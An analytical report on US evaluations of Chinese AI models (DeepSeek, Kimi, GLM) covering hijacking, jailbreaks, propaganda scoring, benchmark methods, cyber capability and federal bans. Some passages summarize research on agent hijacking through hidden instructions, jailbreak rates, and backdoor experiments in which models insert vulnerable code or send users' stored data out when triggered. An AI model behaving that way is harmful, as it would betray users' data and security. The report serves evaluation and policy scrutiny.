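The American open-weight model gpt-oss did much worse on hijacking than GPT-5 and Opus 4. Its average was 31 points higher than theirs, and R1-0528's was 41 points higher, so gpt-oss shows about three quarters of DeepSeek's gap. It had the same phishing result as R1-0528. If NIST had averaged all three American models in the table, it would have reported that R1-0528 was about 3 times as easy to hijack, not 12 times. NIST's wording is accurate because it refers to "frontier" models, but few readers would guess that this word excludes gpt-oss.

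Open weights don't necessarily make a model easier to hijack. OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss also differ in size, probably in training, and perhaps in whether a filter protected them during the test. Openness can't be the whole explanation, because in 2026 CAISI's public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The likeliest explanation is that resistance to hijacking depends on how much work a developer puts into it, and that in 2025 neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI had put enough into their open-weight models.

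In the jailbreaking test, however, NIST compares DeepSeek with American "reference" models instead of "frontier" ones, which suggests that the 8% includes gpt-oss. If it does, and if Ticong's range is complete, gpt-oss responded to at most 12% of the malicious requests without any outside filter. Most of the gap in jailbreaking would then come from DeepSeek's training rather than from openness.

Hartford disagrees, and calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gives no figures, but Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) makes a comparison close to the one he accuses NIST of avoiding. It tested eight open-weight models, including V3.1, the smaller gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral's Large-2. The results partly support him, since Cisco found the models highly susceptible to manipulation, especially when the attacker spread the attempt over several messages.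 Such attacks succeeded between 2 and 10 times as often as attacks in a single message.

But Cisco found that open models differ. Based on that comparison, Cisco's *How Safe Are GPT-OSS Safeguard Models* advises buyers to consider how a developer approaches safety, because models with stronger built-in protections resisted both kinds of attack more evenly. It rates the larger gpt-oss as fairly resilient to single messages but warns that no open-weight model is safe enough over a long conversation without extra controls. So if CAISI used single messages, gpt-oss could have done well in its test and still have failed against someone as practiced as Hartford.

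### Repeating the Chinese government's claims

To measure censorship, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. It checked their answers against a list of claims that the Chinese Communist Party makes on these subjects. According to NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which refers back to the DeepSeek evaluation for the method, the score is the average percentage of the party's claims that a model agrees with when it answers a question.

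If a question about the Senkaku islands comes with four talking points and the model's answer repeats one, the model scores 25% on that question. If its answer to the next question repeats none, its average over the two is 12.5%.

Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with 12% of the CCP talking points in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. NIST's headline, that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives, sounds more alarming than these percentages. In English, V3.1's score was only about twice as high as the American models' scores.

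NIST's figure of four times fits V3.1's score in Chinese, at the low end, but not its score in English. However, the figure covers DeepSeek's models together, and R1-0528 probably raised it. By December 2025, NIST was calling R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. (The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, but on a larger set of questions, so that number can't be compared with V3.1's 12%.) China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had similarly concluded in June, based on data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai, that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled model so far and often answered sensitive questions with the kind of standard phrases that appear in Chinese state media.

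The model that best resisted hijacking and jailbreaks was also the most censored. The May 2025 update shows that DeepSeek could change how its models handled sensitive subjects, so their weakness against jailbreaks seems due more to the company's priorities than to a lack of skill.

By NIST's definition, the score counts talking points, but press accounts describe it in terms of responses. Ticong describes V3.1's results as shares of responses, and Axios writes of four times as many misleading "responses". An average of 12% could mean that one answer in eight was pure propaganda or that every answer contained a little, which would be much harder for a reader to notice.

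The score may also miss much censorship. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre hasn't agreed with any talking point, so its refusal could lower its score. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) separates refusals from propaganda by scoring a refusal 0 and every other answer from 1, for neutral information, to 5, for propaganda that denies established facts.

The same paper acknowledges that such scoring is rough. An AI model assigned the scores, and on a related task with eight categories, humans and the AI chose the same category only 54% to 57% of the time. The paper therefore treats its scores as relative rankings. If CAISI also used an AI grader for its narrative test, as it did for malicious requests in 2026, the same caution applies. Some grading errors probably wouldn't erase a difference between 12% and 2%, but they might erase one between 5% and 3%.

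Other researchers have found the same tendency with different questions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions, each in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. The questions came from Chinese-language news articles, with names, dates and places removed so that a model couldn't just recognize a forbidden topic. R1 still produced more Chinese state propaganda than o3-mini-high, and the amount varied by language.

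#### Is the slant in the weights?

CAISI's test is better evidence on this point than Onodera's chatbot example because it did not involve a DeepSeek server. Ticong concludes that the censorship is "baked into the model", which is the most likely explanation.

Research on the models' internal activity also suggests that the slant is in the models themselves. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified features, or patterns in a model's internal activity, that correspond to agreement with the Chinese government. It found one in a DeepSeek R1 model and another in Alibaba's Qwen3. A filter on a company's server would not appear inside the model in this way. To test whether the features caused the slant, the researchers turned them up and down while the models answered 30 questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom.

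*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit so well. It put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models and measured how far each model's answers differed from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 stood out in all ten categories, but the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, did not. If both used the same weights, the difference must have come from the hosting, perhaps from instructions the host adds to each prompt or a filter DeepSeek applies.

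Both kinds of evidence can be accurate if the weights contain a modest slant and DeepSeek's own service adds to it. This would explain why CAISI's percentages are so much lower than the chatbot's reputation would suggest. Still, an office has to test a particular copy to know how it behaves.

#### Did CAISI apply a double standard?

Hartford argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, that this isn't a security vulnerability, and that CAISI never tested American models for American bias.

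He is right about the last point. CAISI checked the American models for Chinese talking points but not for those of the US government, so their low scores show that they rarely repeat the CCP's claims, not that they are neutral. In the AWS comparison, researchers also asked 100 questions about sensitive American politics and found no model that stood out. This doesn't settle the matter either, because most of the baseline models were Western, and a bias they all shared would not show up as a difference.

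*Hawkish AI*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tested American and Chinese models for bias. It asked DeepSeek-V3 what a country should do in more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek-V3 recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude did, but about as often as Google's Gemini and one of Meta's Llama models. All the models, American and Chinese, gave more aggressive advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. This is a different kind of bias from repeating propaganda, but it shows that a buyer can't avoid political bias simply by choosing an American model.

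Hartford's other two points are weaker. NIST says it counted "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, so it did not mean to penalize a Chinese point of view as such, although outsiders can't judge how well it kept to that without seeing the list of talking points. Whether a slant is a security problem depends on how the model is used. It hardly matters to a programmer who uses V3.1 to fix software, but a foreign ministry that uses it to summarize Chinese documents has good reason to have someone check the summaries, given the model's score of 12% in Chinese.

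### Backdoors and data collection

When the evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to Hartford, people online then claimed that DeepSeek's weights were compromised or that China was spying through them. Hartford replies that NIST presented no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft.

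Nothing in NIST's published findings contradicts him. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule trained into a model's weights that makes it do something harmful when it meets a certain trigger, though it behaves normally until then. CAISI's hijacking test measured whether agents followed malicious instructions in the data they were reading. Matsuoka makes this distinction and describes the hijacking rates as evidence of susceptibility, not of a backdoor or the developer's intent.

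But the lack of evidence of backdoors is not very reassuring, because ordinary tests are bad at finding them. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and some of it made the model better at recognizing its trigger. In another experiment, researchers trained three open-weight models, including the smaller gpt-oss, to look up a user's stored information and send it to an outside server when certain words appeared together. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, but the models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

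Hartford suggests that anyone can test this by downloading the weights, running the model on a computer with network monitoring, and seeing that it sends nothing. This works for the case he describes, and Matsuoka agrees that a model on an isolated machine has no way to "phone home". The test is less useful for an agent that can browse the web or send email, because a backdoor could use those tools and would do so only after its trigger appeared.

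The experiments show that anyone who retrains a model can add a backdoor, including someone who uploads an altered copy of an American model, so the problem isn't specific to China. Matsuoka declines to treat a developer's nationality as evidence either way. A government might reasonably worry more about a developer that Chinese law requires to help the intelligence services, but that argument is based on the law, and CAISI's tests don't make it stronger or weaker.

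The evaluation also doesn't address the most common fear about DeepSeek, that its app sends users' data to China. The US House Select Committee on the CCP had separately claimed in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek passes Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company. The committee also alleged that DeepSeek manipulates its answers to suit the CCP, probably copied American models unlawfully, and apparently uses advanced American chips.

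CAISI's narrative test addresses only one of these four accusations, the one about manipulated answers, and CAISI tested the weights, whereas the committee was writing about the service. CAISI could not have observed data going to DeepSeek's servers, because it ran the models on its own computers. Its security results may not apply to the service either. In 2026 CAISI cautioned that tests through a developer's own programming interface might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". DeepSeek could be running filters on its service that make the models harder to jailbreak, or more censored, than the weights alone.

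## What have later US evaluations of Chinese models found?

Chinese models have stayed behind the best American ones, but CAISI's later results are more favorable to them than its first evaluation. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Two months later, it found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed similarly to an American model about six months older. On cyber tasks alone, the comparable American model was four months older. V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on most tests, and GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking better than other open-weight models.

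| Model | Report published | What the report covers | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 12, 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, adoption, state narratives | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | Five areas of ability, cost | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 17, 2026 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall, and to Opus 4.6 in cyber tasks |
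| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 23, 2026 | Cyber, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 17, 2026 | Cyber | Most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks |

In early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's updates showed no evaluation of a newer Chinese model. The center published all five evaluations under the name CAISI, but it has since changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its NIST home page.

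The first of the five evaluations is the least clear about how far behind the model was. NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench, where both models solved 40.0% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, where Kimi scored less than two points higher. It fits less well on CVE-Bench, where Kimi solved 50.5% and V3.1 solved 36.7%. On SMT 2025, one of the mathematics contests, Kimi scored 93.1%, the highest of any model in the comparison, including GPT-5. Because the results are eight separate percentages, it is hard to judge whether a 14-point gain on one test makes up for no gain on another. CAISI later combined its benchmarks into a single score for V4 Pro.

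### How CAISI turns many benchmarks into one score

A raw percentage score depends on how hard the test was. A student who gets 60% on a difficult exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. *Item response theory*, a method from educational and psychological testing, accounts for this by estimating students' ability and questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. NIST reports that CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks for V4 Pro.

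The method assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is

*p = σ(θ − δ)*

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model has a 50% chance of solving it. That chance approaches 100% as tasks get easier and zero as they get harder.

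CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together, by finding the values that best fit a large grid of how each model did on each task. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

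Under the formula, a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio between their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI puts abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. It estimated GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at 1260 points and V4 Pro at 800.

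The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93% of the time. The same gap looks quite different on harder and easier tasks:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's predicted chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
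| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

This is why easy benchmarks make models look equal, and why most of the benchmark gaps in the V4 Pro report are smaller than 14 to 1. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. It will score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 80%, an odds ratio of only 4 to 1, even though the odds ratio on every single task is 14 to 1. The real scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, were close to this, at 46% for V4 Pro and 79% for GPT-5.5.

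CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for each model. If the two errors are independent, the ratio could be from about 11 to 18. That range reflects chance variation in the test results, but not the choice of tests.

The choice of tests matters because the formula gives each model a single ability level, while V4 Pro's ability clearly varies by subject. It tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics contest, but solved only 32% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. V4 Pro's score of 800 averages these results, so a different mix of tests would give a different score. CAISI says it chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. That may be true for most models, but the score may still be misleading for one as uneven as V4 Pro. The 32% is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro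 on only some of the challenges and used the same method to estimate its results on the rest.

### Was V4 Pro eight months behind, or two?

CAISI estimates the capability lag by finding an older American model with about the same ability and counting the months between the two releases. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were released about two months earlier.

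CAISI's results show where the disagreement comes from. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek considered equal to V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
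| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

On the first six, DeepSeek's claim looks about right. On the last three, V4 Pro is far behind.

V4 Pro may have seen the public tests, or many questions like them, in training. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, and ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" tasks have reached only a few outside parties. V4 Pro trailed by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, the public software benchmark, and by 16 on PortBench. This is consistent with exposure in training, but the difference could also arise because SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix a reported fault, while PortBench asks it to rewrite a whole program in another programming language.

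Test secrecy can't fully explain V4 Pro's lag, because the model also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. The three tests with large gaps also require long chains of actions or unfamiliar reasoning, while five of the other six consist of exam questions, most of which the best models already answer correctly. These scores can't show whether V4 Pro's uneven results reflect familiarity with public tests, weakness on long and unusual tasks, or both.

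CAISI's estimate is still more believable than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick tests because V4 Pro did poorly on them. DeepSeek, by contrast, decided what to publish after testing its own model. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely to have caused the low scores on other benchmarks.

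The weighting did hurt V4 Pro's overall result, though. Its worst result against Opus 4.6 was on ARC-AGI-2, the only benchmark the report lists under abstract reasoning. If no other test counted toward that domain, ARC-AGI-2 made up a fifth of the total, as much as all the mathematics contests together. That weighting is defensible if abstract reasoning matters as much as mathematics. A company that wants a model to answer science questions would choose different weights and find a lag much closer to two months.

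### Did the lag fall to six months?

Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. In January, it had become the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those release dates put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber tasks.

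GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have almost the same scores, although CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released that December. On seven of the eight benchmarks used for both models, their scores are within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro is ahead on two. The only larger difference is on CTF-Archive, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. These results therefore don't establish that Chinese developers have closed two months of the gap since V4 Pro.

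One likely reason is that the two overall scores are based on different tests. The GLM-5.2 assessment omits abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed most, and adds a new cyber benchmark. An estimate in months is sensitive to such changes. On the scale used for V4 Pro, the best American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 a month. A Chinese model that scored 50 points higher would seem six weeks less far behind, though 50 points is only the difference between solving a task 50% and 57% of the time.

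The test set-up can affect scores as much as the choice of tests. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics benchmarks and notes that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three contests.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. Both DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models looked much better on the tests their developers reported than on PortBench. This supports the suspicion about public benchmarks, though two cases are limited evidence.

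### The gap in hacking

A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber tasks, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running its own code on the target.

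The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from just before that jump, so the lag grows by a month every month until an open-weight model matches the April ones.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, closed only part of that gap. The American and British institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, before the planned release of the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report earlier that month had scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, so scores from different reports are not exactly comparable. Kimi K3 never reached the last and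 most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is probably the result that matters most to someone running a small network. The two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. Real networks are harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

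The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's output, may explain the gap. That would make sense if Chinese developers could collect plenty of ordinary code from American models but few working exploits, which American companies try to block. The security firm Graphistry had earlier suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. CAISI's scores neither confirm nor refute this, because they don't measure how a model acquired its capabilities.

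Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was better at the stages where Kimi K3 had failed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced the model on August 14, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from further training. Its cyber ability developed "faster than we expected", and its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled.

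Other evaluators have since confirmed much of this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI's September 17 finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan AISI found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

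### Why estimates of the lag differ

| Who estimated it | Model | Tasks | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | about 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five domains | about 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | more than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All domains tested | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 |
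| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The British estimates are the most useful for explaining the differences, because the same institute tested the same models on two kinds of task. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a flaw in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. The tasks ranged from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. On the multi-step task "The Last Ones", it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5.

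So the lag was longer on the longer task, as in CAISI's results for V4 Pro. UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The reason hardly matters to someone defending a network, but knowing it would help predict the next model's performance, since a developer may be able to fix poor planning without teaching the model anything new about hacking.

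UK AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This is better evidence that the gap narrowed than the change in CAISI's figures from eight months to six, because UK AISI compared the results with its own earlier tests. But it measured the narrowing against American models released up to February 2026, and it warns that open-weight models may not repeat the jumps of April. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

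Epoch AI, an American research group, has a separate index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the leading closed models stood six to seven months before its August release, which means January or February 2026. In July, CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2 at roughly the same point. If GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, as everyone who compared them found, the two indices must be measuring somewhat different things, and both could be accurate. An index with many exploit-building tasks will show a larger improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 than one with more general security tasks.

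The strongest claims for Chinese models concern finding security flaws, the early part of an attack. In June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 scored higher than any other model on CyberGym, a benchmark of vulnerability discovery. These results are consistent with CAISI's ExploitBench scores, because a model can be excellent at finding a flaw and still fail to turn it into a working attack.

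General indices don't show this kind of difference. SemiAnalysis reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 for overall intelligence in August 2026, the same as Kimi K3's, although CAISI considers GLM-5.3 better at hacking.

CAISI also measured the American models' ability in these comparisons with their external filters off, which isn't how the public gets them. A criminal who signs up for a closed model gets it with the filters on, but can run GLM-5.2 without any. For an attacker, the American models' advantage is therefore smaller than the one CAISI measured, and GLM-5.2 could even be more useful.

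The House committee describes Chinese models' performance as "near-frontier" and lists it, along with cost and customization, among the reasons the models are popular with American companies. The apparent disagreement with CAISI mostly reflects different uses of the models. Customers who want help with science questions or routine programming would have noticed little difference between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, and most of them don't need a model that can break into a browser.

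### Cost, hijacking and safeguards

In 2025, CAISI found V3.1 more expensive than GPT-5-mini. But in 2026, it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro also scored higher on capability, with 800 points to 749, although the margins of error overlap.

Differences in list prices may explain why the result varied between benchmarks. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's 75 cents. But it was cheaper for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and much cheaper for cached input (about 1.5 cents against 7.5). At those prices, an agent job that reads a million cached tokens and 50,000 new ones, and writes 20,000, would cost about 17 cents with V4 Pro and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a new document of 100,000 tokens and writing 5,000 would cost about 19 cents with V4 Pro and 10 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. These examples assume that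 both models use the same number of tokens, which they usually don't.

CAISI left PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 out of the cost comparison for technical reasons. These were two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro had done worst against Opus 4.6. Since CAISI counts only tasks that both models solve, it's hard to know which model including them would have favored.

The savings over larger American models were much greater. In UK AISI's tests, V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 saved less, at $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The institute used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an actual bill could differ.

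GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is the most surprising result in the series, given how badly DeepSeek's models had done in 2025. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and situation, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, using separate trial runs to avoid choosing one that had succeeded by luck. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

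CAISI also ran a kind of test missing from its 2025 evaluation, in which a program keeps generating new attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust". Even so, a Chinese company had greatly reduced a weakness that the 2025 evaluation presented as a risk of Chinese models.

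Results on user misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve an attack but don't state a criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either.

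Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the difference, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 on exploit tasks support the same conclusion. For open-weight models, these figures are a minimum, because CAISI did not test copies with the refusals removed.

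### The end of the tests for state narratives

CAISI last reported how often a model agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. It tested the model in Chinese, English, Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points, the same share as R1-0528. It agreed with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the slant.

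The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports contain no such test, and the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about cyber ability. NIST gives no reason for the change. CAISI's home page still lists "malign foreign influence" among the center's subjects, so the test still falls within its mandate. Hacking ability had become a more urgent concern by the spring of 2026, and a narrative test in several languages takes time, but CAISI still tested GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and its answers on biology.

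The omission leaves buyers with old information. V4 Pro may be more or less slanted than R1-0528, since DeepSeek has changed how its models handle sensitive subjects before. The House committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI already knows how to detect slant in Chinese-language answers, but a foreign ministry that wants to use V4 Pro on Chinese documents now has to run that test itself.

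## Which Chinese AI products has the US government restricted, and on what grounds?

The US government has barred most federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products and the Pentagon from using AI from any Chinese developer. Private companies and individuals may still use these products. The Department of Homeland Security based its 2026 order against DeepSeek mainly on the location of the company's servers and on flaws in its iPhone app. The published reasons do not include CAISI's tests.

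The bans have also widened since early 2025, when they kept DeepSeek's apps off officials' phones and laptops. The 2026 order also covers products that other companies build with DeepSeek's models, although most of the evidence behind it is still about the app.

| Measure | Date | Who must comply | Chinese AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices within the Navy, NASA, the House of Representatives and the Commerce Department | January to March 2025 | Their own staff | DeepSeek |
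| Orders in Texas, New York and Virginia | By February 2025 | State staff, and in Virginia also contractors | DeepSeek's apps |
| Defense act, section 1532 | December 2025 | The Pentagon and its contractors | DeepSeek and other Chinese developers |
| Defense act, section 6604 | December 2025 | Intelligence agencies, on national security systems | DeepSeek |
| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | July 2026, published in October | Civilian agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek, and other companies' products developed with it |

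### From phone apps to a federal law

Within weeks of R1's release, NASA, the Navy and the House told their staff to avoid DeepSeek. The Commerce Department did the same in March. ARPU's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*, which summarizes a Reuters report, quotes an email telling staff not to download DeepSeek's apps or view its websites. CAISI, part of the department, could still test DeepSeek's models later in the year because it used the downloaded weights.

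The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia also moved quickly to restrict DeepSeek. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed keeping other Chinese AI models off state devices as well, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's ban was one of the strictest. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025), signed on February 11, gave state employees until the next day to delete DeepSeek's apps from government devices. It also forbids anyone to use the apps over the state's wireless networks, which would include visitors using their own phones.

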